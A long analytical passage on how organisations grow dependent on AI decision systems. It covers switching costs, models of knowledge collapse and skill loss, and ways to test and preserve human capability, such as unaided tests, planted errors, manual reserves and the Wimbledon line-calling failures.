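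The evidence is thin because only three of the 16 people interviewed had used both the old program and its replacement. The company also had the advantages of a written law, an old program that followed explicit rules, and a supplier that was still in business. A screening service would have much less to copy if its supplier had gone bankrupt and its system had learned from examples.

In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen says that losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. The accountants' manager was glad that they understood the work again, but he still expected the company to automate more because profit margins in outsourced accounting were thin.

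### Suppliers and competitors

A customer that can't easily leave has little bargaining power when its contract comes up for renewal. Suppose the screening service pays $200,000 a year for the system, and five specialists would cost $500,000 a year. While it still employs the specialists, it can threaten to go back to them if the price rises much above $500,000, leaving aside the value of fewer errors. Once they have gone, it would also have to spend $900,000 rebuilding the team. Going back would then cost $2.4 million over a three-year contract, so the supplier could charge up to $800,000 a year before the service did better by leaving.

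Economists call the expense of moving to an alternative a *switching cost*. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) write that suppliers often compete hard for new customers with low prices, then charge them more once they are locked in. The early bargain can make up for the higher prices later, but Farrell and Klemperer think lock-in more often weakens competition. The manager who signs the first contract may also have left before the price rises, so that her successor has to pay it.

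A rival supplier can protect the service better than its old specialists did. If another company offers an equally good system for $200,000 a year, and moving to it costs $150,000, the current supplier can charge no more than $250,000 a year over a three-year contract before switching becomes cheaper. So the service might be unable to run without some system, yet depend very little on any one supplier. But a rival doesn't help if both systems rely on the same underlying model and that model becomes unavailable.

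Competition between organisations that use these systems can also make it hard to keep staff who can do the work without them. Suppose two firms are bidding to screen 10,000 files a year, and both pay $200,000 for the same system, or $20 a file. One also spends $200,000 on keeping two specialists in practice, which raises its costs to $40 a file. In an ordinary year the firms make the same number of errors, so a client comparing price and accuracy will choose the cheaper one. Even if there is a one-in-ten chance each year of losing the system, the cheaper firm has a 59% chance of getting through five years without losing it, and by then the other firm may have closed.

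The careful firm could survive if it earned enough when the system failed. To recover ten years of extra salaries from one bad year, it would need an additional $2 million, or $500 for each of the 4,000 files its two specialists could decide. Desperate clients might pay that, but fixed-price contracts would prevent the firm from charging it. Clients who expect the government to rescue them also have little reason to pay for a careful supplier in advance. The Finnish manager's single remark about thin margins fits this argument, but we don't know how often these pressures drive out organisations that keep people in reserve.

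### Learning that benefits other people

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the problem to a whole economy. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. In their model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

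When people work out their own problems, they also add to what everyone knows. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also learns a little about the disease that other doctors can use. She is rewarded for treating the patient, and her contribution to shared knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she makes less effort, and other doctors learn less.

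General knowledge also goes out of date as diseases, markets and technologies change. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by X, the precision of society's best estimate of how things stand (the inverse of the estimate's variance). It changes from one period to the next according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + Lₜ) + Σ²,

where L is what everyone's effort adds and Σ² is how much the world changes. With invented values of 4 for both X and L, and 0.125 for Σ², learning raises X to 8 and change brings it back to 4, so knowledge holds steady. If L drops to 1 and stays there, X falls to about 3.1 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.4. But L wouldn't stay at 1. With less general knowledge, working hard on a particular case also achieves less, so people cut their effort again.

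This decline can feed itself all the way to zero only if people respond strongly to the reward for a little more effort. In the model, effort is proportional to that reward raised to a power ε, the *elasticity* of effort. If ε is 1, halving the reward halves the effort. A trap at zero exists only if ε is above 4, which means halving the reward cuts effort to less than a sixteenth.

In that case there is a tipping point. If general knowledge starts above it, people keep learning enough to sustain a high level, but if it starts below, they learn less and less until none is left. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, a high level cannot be sustained, and knowledge collapses wherever it started. If ε is below 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but knowledge does not collapse in this way.

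Cutting effort to a sixteenth is drastic, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that doctors cannot reduce their learning that far because they must train for a minimum number of years. But someone who answers strangers' programming questions for free could easily stop. So the model gives more reason to worry about voluntary sharing than about licensed professions, unless a profession relaxes its training requirements because AI seems to make them unnecessary.

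### Why better advice could leave people worse off

A good decision in this model needs both kinds of knowledge, so its probability is roughly the chance of being right about the general question multiplied by the chance of being right about the particular case. These invented figures show how more accurate AI could first help and then harm:

| | Right about the general question | Right about the case | Right about both |
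|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Fairly accurate AI | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Very accurate AI | 50% | 99% | about 50% |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that people's long-run welfare peaks at some level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it, even after counting the effort they save. Advice that is already good has little room to improve, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. The decline occurs whether ε is above or below 4, so it doesn't require a tipping point. It also occurs even though each person is better off taking the advice she is offered.

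They propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. In an economy at risk of the trap, AI recommendations would be banned temporarily, so that people learn for themselves until general knowledge has recovered, and then permanently capped at the most beneficial accuracy. MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), presents both stages as generally necessary. In the paper itself, the ban is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough, and the cap has no effect if AI's accuracy is already below it.

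If a cap on accuracy raised the screening system's error rate from 5% to 7%, 200 more applicants a year would get the wrong answer so that other people would keep learning. A service that adopted the cap alone would harm its applicants and contribute almost nothing to general knowledge, so a regulator would have to impose it on every service. The regulator would also need to know what level of accuracy is best, which nobody has estimated. A government would have to answer to people harmed during a temporary ban. Acemoglu and colleagues give those people no weight, however long the ban lasts, because they judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future.

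Wider pooling of what people learn is a more attractive policy because, in this model, it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But its effect may depend on who does the pooling. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a different model to show that learning gets worse in at least one respect when a single global AI system for combining people's knowledge replaces several specialised ones.

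### AI that learns from people who use AI

In the knowledge-collapse model, AI advice about particular cases stays accurate while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) instead models an economy in which heavy use makes the AI itself worse than it could be. The AI learns from a record of what workers did. Workers who do a task themselves add their own expertise to the record, while those who delegate mostly add information the AI already had. Each worker gets the full convenience of delegating but bears only a tiny share of the harm from worse data, so people delegate too much. They also get out of practice, and some become permanently dependent on AI.

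Cai sets the model's values to match pre-AI wage growth, job turnover, early AI use and evidence about learning. When new workers start with the lowest skill, people choose an average AI intensity of 0.88, where 1 means full delegation. Someone choosing for the good of everyone would set it at 0.39. In the long run, data quality would then be 51% higher and lifetime welfare 11.8% higher. But people would produce less while they rebuilt their skills, and once Cai counts those years, the welfare gain shrinks to 0.3%. So a policy that greatly benefits later generations could be worth almost nothing to people alive now.

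Even the best policy leaves some low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI, because they can't rebuild enough skill within a career to make the effort worthwhile. Better technology doesn't solve the problem either, because AI can't extract expertise that nobody has recorded. When Cai makes the AI twenty times better at extracting information from data, people's average use rises to 0.99.

The two models therefore lead to different policies. Acemoglu and colleagues would deliberately make AI less accurate, while Cai would limit how much people use it and expect it to become more accurate as a result.

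Cai's mechanism is weaker where later events show who was right, because the AI can learn from those events instead of from people's decisions. For example, a system that reads scans can learn from biopsies. The screening service can only partly learn this way if it never finds out what would have happened to the applicants it refused.

Experiments with small language models show that data can degrade in this way. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes training a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then training each later version on text from the one before. After twelve rounds, the training text contained 20% as much of the book's rarer vocabulary as at the start. When 10% of each round's text came fresh from the book, the figure was 49%, and with 30% it was 75%. Keeping all the earlier text prevented the loss entirely.

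Old text can't contain new facts, however. In Le's theory, the share of facts a series of models eventually gets right is

q = φ / [1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)],

where φ is the share supplied by fresh human data, σ is how faithfully each model copies the last, and u is the share of facts that change between models. Suppose copying is perfect and a tenth of facts change each time. If fresh data supplies 30% of the facts, the models get 81% right. If it supplies only 10%, they get 53% right, and many of the rest are answers that used to be true.

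This decline may partly correct itself. As a model becomes less reliable, more people have reason to find things out themselves, and what they write can improve the next model. In Le's account, reliability settles where asking the model and finding out for oneself are equally worthwhile, so some people always keep learning. This correction depends on people still knowing how to find things out without the model.

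### Criticisms of the knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, so it can show that collapse is possible but not that it is likely. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. This elasticity probably also differs between fields, so a single economy-wide figure could be misleading.

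They also object that people may use the time they save to work on harder problems. A doctor who no longer puzzles over routine cases might do research that helps everyone. If enough people did this, general knowledge could grow as AI improved, and the model's central mechanism would fail. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let people partly separate the two kinds of learning. Collapse is still possible in that version, but it requires an even stronger response to falling rewards.

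The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research showing that its activity fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. *The Capability Transfer* reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026, though the decline began before language models existed.

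This is a loss of public discussion, but it doesn't show how much knowledge programmers have lost. As Kallel and El Louadi say, programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats or on their employers' internal sites. Many of the missing questions may also have had answers already. To find that out, researchers would need to measure whether programmers still solve new problems and whether others can find the solutions.

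Another criticism is that the model leaves out experts whose main job is to produce or preserve general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares these experts to grandmothers, who pass on what they know without expecting the rewards that motivate younger adults. Teachers and researchers may keep adding to general knowledge even if everyone else stops, which would prevent it from falling to zero.

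This is a good objection to the prediction of complete collapse, but a weaker one to the prediction of serious decline. Mathematically, a steady supply of knowledge from such experts works like the knowledge that AI generates for itself in one of the model's extensions. In that extension, general knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate AI still lowers it. A profession that stops training juniors will also eventually run out of experts.

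Critics have also questioned the claim that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can add to it where a computer can check the results, as in formal mathematics, and they extend their model to cover this case. They still predict that general knowledge will erode if AI can't fully replace what people discover. Whether it can will vary by field and may change as systems improve.

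Kallel and El Louadi think that making AI deliberately less accurate is politically infeasible, and add that people have often raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. The political point seems right, but the historical comparison is weaker because those technologies didn't give people finished answers to their particular problems. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the mechanism and expects markets to make it worse, because they pay well for predictions about individuals and poorly for checking whether shared knowledge is true. He offers this as an interpretation and doesn't test it.

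### Institutions that no longer need people

In these models, people lose knowledge, but the economy still serves them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could change. Companies currently need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on institutions by striking, leaving or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond.

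People could lose control of institutions without any AI system seizing power. A company that replaces its staff may simply be keeping up with its competitors. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies then has less reason to care whether ordinary people can find work, and those companies have more money to spend on influencing the law. People might keep their votes and shares (formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms) but no longer control what institutions do (real authority). By the time they wanted to reverse this, they might have nothing left to bargain with.

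This is a conjecture, with little evidence so far to test it. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive a large change in the source of a government's revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, police and army, so it hasn't faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

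Another objection is that institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and the severely ill. Votes, laws and ordinary concern for others protect them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these people have relatives who work and pay taxes, and that protection might weaken if nobody's work were needed. The two sides would then disagree about how long laws and moral commitments last once the people they protect have lost their economic power, and there is no close historical precedent.

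A more practical objection is that people would have AI to help them too. Systems that reliably did what their users wanted could explain a harmful law to voters, help them organise and keep watch on officials. This would help a great deal unless anyone who used AI for purposes other than winning lost out to competitors. A company that spent money on its neighbours' welfare, for example, might lose to one that didn't. But competition is seldom so strict, and as long as voters still control their government, it can tax or regulate all the competitors at once.

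It is also unclear whether people as a whole would lose power. At least at first, somebody would own the AI companies and command the automated armies, so the more immediate danger may be that a few people gain control over everyone else. That could be just as bad for most people, but it would make the question of who owns AI and who controls armed force more urgent than preserving jobs that machines do better.

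## Testing whether a delegated decision could be taken back

Once the system decides every file, the screening service makes 500 errors a year whether or not five specialists stay in practice. Keeping them in practice would make a difference only when the system stopped working.

Some figures even make a decline look like progress. In an example from Heydari's *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (2026), people first score 90 with AI and 80 without it, and later score 85 with it and 70 without. The AI's apparent contribution has risen from 10 points to 15, although people now do worse both with and without it. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues point out in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) that public records of AI failures also tend to miss a gradual loss of skill, because they cover harms visible enough for someone to report.

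A manager who wants to know whether she could take back a delegated decision has to test this directly. She can measure how well her staff decide new cases without the system, how often they are right to override it, and how many planted system errors they catch. She also needs to know how many people can decide cases alone, and how much time and money it would take to restore the service without the system.

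### How well people decide alone

To measure unaided performance, the service picks live files at random and gives them to specialists with the system's answer and any past scores removed. The specialists get their usual time and can telephone applicants as they normally would. Their answers don't have to take effect, so the test needn't harm anyone. The test should include everyone the service would count on in an emergency, since volunteers would probably be the people who had kept up their skills.

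Suppose the specialists were right on 92% of files before the handover, and the manager wants to know if they have slipped to 86%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, each round of testing needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.92 × 0.08 + 0.86 × 0.14] / 0.06² ≈ 420 files.

She needs 420 files for the baseline, collected before the handover, and 420 for the later test. At eight files a day, each round takes about 53 days of specialists' time, or just over two weeks for a team of five. To detect a fall to 89%, she would need about 1,500 files per round. With 100 per round, she could reliably detect only a fall to about 78% or lower. The test also can't show which specialist's accuracy has fallen, because each of the five decides only 84 files.

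Both rounds need the same mix of files. In the earlier example, specialists erred in 7% of routine files and 12% of complex ones. If the service now sends them only complex files, they will be right 88% of the time without having lost any skill. A manager who compared this with the old 92% would wrongly worry that they had got worse.

A much smaller test is enough if she only wants to know whether going back would be a disaster. In the earlier example, where the system was unavailable one year in ten, the limit was an error rate of 35%. If her staff's true rate is 14%, a test of about 40 files has an 80% chance of showing that they are below that limit. A small service that can't test 420 files could start with this smaller test.

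*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes repeating such "AI-off" tests and dividing the change in performance by the time between them. A fall from 92% to 86% over two years is a drift of −3 percentage points a year. The paper recommends using AI only in ways that keep this rate at or above zero. That seems too strict for the screening service, which could lose several points and still be better off with the system. The paper's "dependency ratio", which divides the AI's performance by the performance of the AI and people together, is less useful here. When the system decides everything, the ratio is 1 whether the service employs five specialists or none.

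An unaided test also can't show what caused a decline. As Heydari notes, it measures what people can do after working with AI, not what they could have done if they had never used it. To find the cause, the service would need to compare its staff with a group that had kept working without the system. But a manager who has to cope with an outage next month mainly needs to know what her staff can do now.

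### Whether people know what the system doesn't

Two groups can have the same unaided accuracy but differ greatly in how many of the AI's errors they could catch. Heydari shows this with a simple model of 25 equally common types of case. The AI always gets 20 types right and the other 5 wrong, so it is 80% accurate. A person can initially solve 10 of the types the AI gets right and 1 of the types it gets wrong.

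If she then works from the AI's answers, she learns only the types that the AI gets right. If she instead tries each case herself before getting feedback, she can learn any type. Heydari stops both kinds of training once she knows 17 of the 25 types, which makes her 68% accurate on her own.

| | Working from the AI's answers | Trying each case first |
|---|---|---|
| Types she knows that the AI gets right | 16 of 20 | 14.3 of 20 on average |
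| Types she knows that the AI gets wrong | 1 of 5 | 2.7 of 5 on average |
| Unaided accuracy | 68% | 68% |

People who learned from the AI's answers and people who tried each case first would be equally good replacements for the AI if it disappeared, but the second group is better at checking it while it is running. Over 10,000 cases, the AI makes 2,000 errors. People who learned from its answers know how to solve 400 of the cases it gets wrong, and people who tried each case first know how to solve about 1,090.

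These results come from a model, not measurements of real people, and the difference depends on Heydari's assumption that nobody learns about the AI's blind spots by reading its wrong answers. People who know the right answer may also fail to overrule a machine that seems confident. Even so, the model shows why a test of unaided accuracy can miss a weakness in oversight, and why a service also has to test its staff on cases the system gets wrong.

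A random sample of files contains too few of the screening system's errors to measure reliably how often specialists catch them. The system errs in 5% of cases, so 420 files include about 21 errors. If specialists catch 12 of the 21, their true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 78%. The service can get a better estimate by putting files with a wrong system answer into the specialists' ordinary queue and counting how many they correct. With 100 of these planted errors, the result would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

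The planted errors should be mistakes the system has made, such as decisions that applicants overturned on appeal. If someone reverses the answer on an easy file, reviewers will catch it and look better than they are. The service also has to intercept these files before a wrong decision reaches an applicant. It should plant about two a week, because a hundred in one week would be a third of that week's files, and the reviewers would soon notice.

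A collection of known mistakes leaves out those nobody noticed, which may be the most important. It can also go out of date. In Heydari's model, if an update leaves the AI 80% accurate but moves four of its five blind spots to types it used to get right, the people who tried each case first lose their advantage. If all five move, the other group becomes slightly better at covering the AI's errors. So the service should collect new mistakes and test its reviewers again after a major update.

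The service can find out whether reviewers miss planted errors through lack of skill or lack of attention by giving them a similar batch and warning them that it contains errors. If the share they catch rises from 50% in their ordinary work to 90% after the warning, the problem is attention. If it stays at 50%, the problem is probably skill.

### Reading the record of overrides

Overrides are easy to track, because the service only has to record each one with its reason and check it against the outcome once it is known. When all errors are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half are right, but for detecting dependency, the trend in the share that are right matters more than its level.

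A fall in the share of overrides that prove right is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose specialists read all 10,000 files and override the system whenever they disagree with it, and that their errors are independent of the system's:

| | Overrides a year | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists 92% accurate, system 95% | 1,220 | 38% |
| Specialists slip to 86% | 1,760 | 24% |
| System improves to 97% | 1,052 | 26% |

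The share of overrides that are correct falls by about the same amount whether the specialists get worse or the system gets better. The number of overrides helps tell these apart, because it rises if the specialists get worse and falls if the system gets better. If it falls almost to zero while the system still makes 500 errors a year, the specialists have probably stopped reading the files. The service then has too few overrides to judge them by, and needs to plant errors to find out what they would catch.

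### How many people, how long and how much

The service should count the people who have recently passed a test of deciding files without the machine, because a list of job titles will overstate how many can. It should then work out how many files they could decide each day. Forty files arrive each working day and one specialist can decide eight, so three qualified people could handle 60% of the work. The service should also record which of them could train someone else.

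The time needed to go back is easy to underestimate, because replacing the staff doesn't clear the backlog. In the earlier example of a supplier withdrawing the system, 6,000 files piled up during the nine months it took to rebuild a team of five. That team can only keep pace with new files, so the backlog stays at 6,000. Two extra specialists could clear it in another 18 months, returning the service to normal after 27 months in total. They would cost $300,000 if each earns $100,000 a year.

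A manager can estimate much of this on paper, but only a rehearsal will reveal steps that everyone has forgotten, like those the Finnish accountants discovered after their company replaced its software. For a week, she could have staff handle a fifth of the files without the system or anything connected to it, including its forms and its supplier's help desk. She should note every point where they get stuck. If the rehearsal runs longer, she can also plot their accuracy week by week to produce what Heydari calls a relearning curve. Specialists who start at 80% and reach 90% within six weeks are much easier to rely on than those who stay at 80%.

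### Wimbledon without line judges

From 2007 to 2024, line judges at the Wimbledon tennis championships called balls in or out, and players could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, check it. The club then tested a version that makes every call itself. Wimbledon's *Operational updates for The Championships 2025* (2024) announced that the technology was "sufficiently robust" to replace the line judges in 2025.

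About 300 line judges lost that role at Wimbledon. About 80 people stayed on as "match assistants", who would step in if the system failed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wimbledon's human touch yields to electronic eyes* (2025). But their ordinary work didn't involve standing where a line judge stands or watching a line. In Wimbledon's *Meet the match assistants* (2025), a former line judge says that two assistants sit near the chair umpire, open new balls, measure the net and escort players to the toilet.

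On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova played Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball long. The system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and telephoned for advice while television replays showed that the ball was out. He then ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

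The club first said that an operator had turned the system off for that one point. BBC Sport's *'Human error'* reports that the club later found that part of one side of the court had gone untracked for a whole game. The system had missed three calls, two of which Helwerth had made himself without knowing that it was off. AP's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech that replaced* adds that two other officials, one responsible for reviewing calls and the other for Hawk-Eye, should have told him but didn't.

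If the system fails to make a call, the umpire makes it under the rules, and the players replay the point only if he can't tell whether the ball was in. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed that Helwerth hadn't seen the ball properly, but Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had seen it out. If she is right, he had the authority and the information to make the correct call but didn't make it. Bolton maintained that he had acted "entirely correctly" (Sridhar, 2025, *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests*).

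The next day, the club removed the operators' ability to turn off ball tracking by hand and said this error could not happen again. Bolton said the club had not needed to bring line judges back, only to have the system on. She was right that the mistake wasn't one of measurement, and the change was a sensible way to prevent that accident. But it didn't bring back line judges or the players' right to challenge a call, and it couldn't prevent failures with other causes. *The All England Club says video review is coming to six courts* reports that officials had to order another replay after a system failure in a quarter-final of the same tournament.

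In 2026 Wimbledon introduced video reviews, but only for the umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) reports that players still can't challenge the electronic line calls. By that summer, Wimbledon's *Officials cover more than 760 matches during The Championships* listed 64 match assistants, 16 fewer than the year before.

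A larger failure came on 24 June 2026, when a power cut disabled line calling during the qualifying tournament at Roehampton, according to Putney News' *Lights out at Roehampton*. Sixteen matches stopped at about 12:15 and resumed at about 13:25, after the organisers had postponed the restart several times (Bluewin's *Les matches des qualifs interrompus par une panne insolite* gives the times). Nobody took over the line calls while the system was down. An umpire quoted in BBC Sport's *Will 'sport's best dressed officials' be missed at Wimbledon?* says the technology left nine fewer people on court, so fully staffing sixteen matches would have required 144 line judges.

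Waiting an hour was probably the right decision, and it doesn't prove that Wimbledon is dependent on the system. A week-long failure would have been much harder to wait out, because the main tournament began five days later. There are still line judges who could replace the system, because the French Open and many smaller events use them. In the BBC article, Pauline Eyre, a former line judge, fears that fewer people will take up the work without the prospect of Wimbledon, but the head of the British officials' association says new officials now train in both line calling and umpiring from the start.

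The club could learn a good deal at little expense by secretly disabling tracking on one side of the court during a practice match and timing how long the officials take to notice. In 2025, they noticed only after three missed calls, and a player had to stop the match.

### Warning signs between tests

A service can't run these tests every month, but its manager can watch for signs that one is overdue:

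- Specialists ask to see the system's answer before they commit to their own, or the unaided test keeps slipping because everyone is too busy. Unaided accuracy may be falling.
- Overrides become rare, although appeals and later outcomes show that the system errs as often as before. The share that prove right will then rest on a handful of cases.
- Reviewers approve the system's wrong answers as quickly as its right ones. She should plant some errors to see how many they catch.
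- The same two people handle every difficult file, and nobody hired since the system arrived has ever decided one alone. The number of staff who could take over is probably smaller than the staff list suggests.
- When the system goes down for an afternoon, everyone waits for it to come back. That may be sensible for an afternoon, but if nobody can say what they would do on the third day, the service doesn't know how long it would take to go back or what it would cost.

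## Safeguards against dependency and what they cost

A manager who waits for the warning signs may have nobody left to call back. She needs safeguards earlier, while the service still seems to be doing well without them. Each safeguard requires money or time, or reduces accuracy.

### What a safeguard has to do

While the system decides every file, the specialists' declining skill doesn't affect the error count. A rule to retrain them once errors passed 600 a year would never be triggered, so a safeguard has to take effect before the results get worse.

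A safeguard also can't depend on the alertness of people who already rely on the system, as a reminder to be careful does. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to flag, though nobody had told them to stop looking. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some measures keep working even as a supervisor's judgement declines. Their examples include breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors, later audits, and a rule that nobody oversees work they would benefit from approving.

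Cost pressure is harder to deal with. In an ordinary year a safeguard brings no visible benefit, so a manager who cuts it will look efficient. A firm that pays for one may also lose its clients to a cheaper competitor.

Finally, someone has to test the safeguard. The umpire at Wimbledon could have made the line calls himself, but he didn't know that part of the system was off.

### Keeping some cases for people

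The most direct way to keep specialists in practice is to keep giving them cases. Suppose the service sends a random 1,000 of its 10,000 files to specialists each year and lets their decisions stand. If they err in 8% of those files and the system would have erred in 5%, this adds 30 errors a year, compared with the 200 that capping the system's accuracy would add in the earlier example.

In return, the specialists stay at 8%. If they would otherwise slip to 14%, the reserve prevents six errors in every hundred files they have to decide without the system. It pays for itself once the number of those files reaches

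1,000 × (8% − 5%) / (14% − 8%) = 500 a year.

At 40 files a day, that means 12 or 13 working days without the system in an average year, or one ten-week outage every four years. If the service loses the system for one year in ten, the reserve adds 270 errors over the nine years with the system and prevents 600 in the year without it.

The reserve also takes up 125 days of specialists' time a year, worth $50,000 if each earns $100,000. Over the decade, the service would pay $450,000 to make 330 fewer errors, or about $1,400 per error avoided. This assumes that all five specialists have other useful work, such as appeals. If their only work were to decide 1,000 files between them, the service would pay $500,000 a year.

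Nobody knows whether 1,000 files a year, or 200 per specialist instead of 2,000, would be enough to maintain the specialists' skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with its default values, someone who always delegates 90% of her tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.05 out of 1. In Caosun and Aral's, she keeps a tenth of her potential. Real experts probably keep much more, since neither model uses measured rates of forgetting, but the models don't support a reserve as small as 10%. If the reserve only kept the specialists' error rate at 11%, it would add 60 errors a year and prevent only three errors per hundred files, so the break-even point would rise from 500 files to 2,000.

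The service could give two specialists 500 files each, which would probably maintain their skills better than giving five specialists 200 each. In an outage, though, two people could decide only 16 of the 40 files that arrive each day.

Airlines have used a similar safeguard for years. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, on ordinary flights as well as in training. A pilot can practise in good weather with a colleague watching, so a poorly flown approach usually harms nobody. The screening service could likewise reserve for its specialists the files where mistakes are easy to correct, though they would then get less practice on the files that matter most.

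The alert was only advice, and in 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. American rules have since required airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres manually, and an inspector can check that training much more easily.

The practice also has to cover the right skill. Casner's pilots could still handle the aircraft, but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Pilots don't practise keeping track of these things if they steer by hand while the computer works out the route. Similarly, writing up the reasons for the system's answer doesn't give a specialist practice in deciding.

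Specialists could train on old files instead, much as pilots train in a simulator. This adds no errors, and they can find out immediately whether they were right. But they can't call the applicant, and they see only files whose outcomes the service knows, so old files are better as a supplement to live ones than as a replacement.

The service also has to justify the reserve to the people in it. Of the 1,000 applicants, about 76 would get a wrong answer from a specialist where the system would have been right, and 46 would get a right answer where the system would have been wrong. The service can tell the 76 that the practice protects later applicants, but this is a good reason only if an outage is fairly likely.

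### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

The 30 extra errors disappear if each specialist records her decision before seeing the system's, but the system's answer still stands. Recording her decision first means she has to work the file out for herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this "pre-commitment" because it prevents people from anchoring on the machine's answer and leaves a record for later analysis.

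The service still pays $50,000 for the specialists' time, and it may get less effort for the money, because a specialist who knows that her answers change nothing has little reason to make a third telephone call. The service could make her answers final on a random tenth of these files, without telling her which. She would then have to treat every file as if it counted, and the service would add only three errors a year.

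Making the specialist's answers final has another benefit if the service learns the truth only about the people it accepts. The system wrongly refuses about 25 of every 1,000 applicants. A specialist would accept 23 of them, and the service would then learn that the system had been wrong about those 23.

| Treatment of the 1,000 files | Extra errors a year | Wrongful refusals by the system that the service would discover |
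|---|---|---|
| Specialists' answers stand | 30 | 23 |
| System's answers stand | 0 | 0 |
| Specialists' answers stand on a secret random 100 | 3 | about 2 |

So the extra errors buy some information about the people whom the system refuses, which the service can't get for nothing.

Deciding first could even reduce errors. The specialists and the system would disagree on about 122 of the 1,000 files, including 46 of the 50 that the system got wrong. If a second person reviewed each disagreement and corrected half of those 46 without overturning any correct answers, the service would make 23 fewer errors a year.

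This safeguard has some experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021, cited by Mitchell and colleagues) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's answer and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

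Staff will therefore probably ask the manager to drop the extra step, and she will be tempted to agree. The software can make specialists enter an answer first, but it can't stop them from guessing when they are in a hurry. The service could time them or count how often they change their minds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the data to judge performance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it.

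### Noticing when the system gets worse

The specialists' answers on these 1,000 files also let the service keep comparing people with the system. Suppose the system's error rate rises from 5% to 12% after an update and nobody notices for half a year. The system would make 350 extra errors in that time. The reserve adds 30 errors a year when specialists' answers stand, so it would take nearly twelve years to add as many.

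The comparison can give a warning before any outcomes arrive. If the specialists' errors are independent of the system's, they normally disagree with it on 12.2% of files. After the slip, they disagree on about 18%. By the usual standards of proof, the service needs about 270 files to detect that rise, which takes a little over three months at 1,000 files a year. The system makes about 190 extra errors in that time, so the comparison prevents about 160. If a slip of this size happened every five years, the errors prevented would offset the reserve's 30 errors a year, even if the service never lost the system.

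More disagreement doesn't show whether the system or the specialists have got worse, since it would rise almost as much if the specialists' accuracy fell to 86%. The manager can start by running the current system on old files, as she would if its lead over the specialists had grown.

A second system could make a similar comparison on all 10,000 files. Suppose it errs in 6% of cases, its errors are independent of the first system's, and it costs $200,000 a year. The two disagree on 1,040 files, and a specialist can decide those in about half a year. If she is right on 92% of them, she makes 83 errors. Both systems are wrong on another 30 files, so the service makes 113 errors a year instead of 500, for about $250,000. This check works even if the staff become very inattentive, because a computer finds the disagreements.

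That result depends heavily on the two systems' errors being independent. Systems that learned from the same past decisions, or that use the same underlying model, may well make the same mistakes. If the second system also makes 400 of the first system's 500 errors, they disagree on only 300 files, and the service still makes 424 errors. The specialist might also do worse than usual on files where two good systems disagree. If she were right on only 60% of the 1,040, the service would make 446 errors even if the systems' errors were independent.

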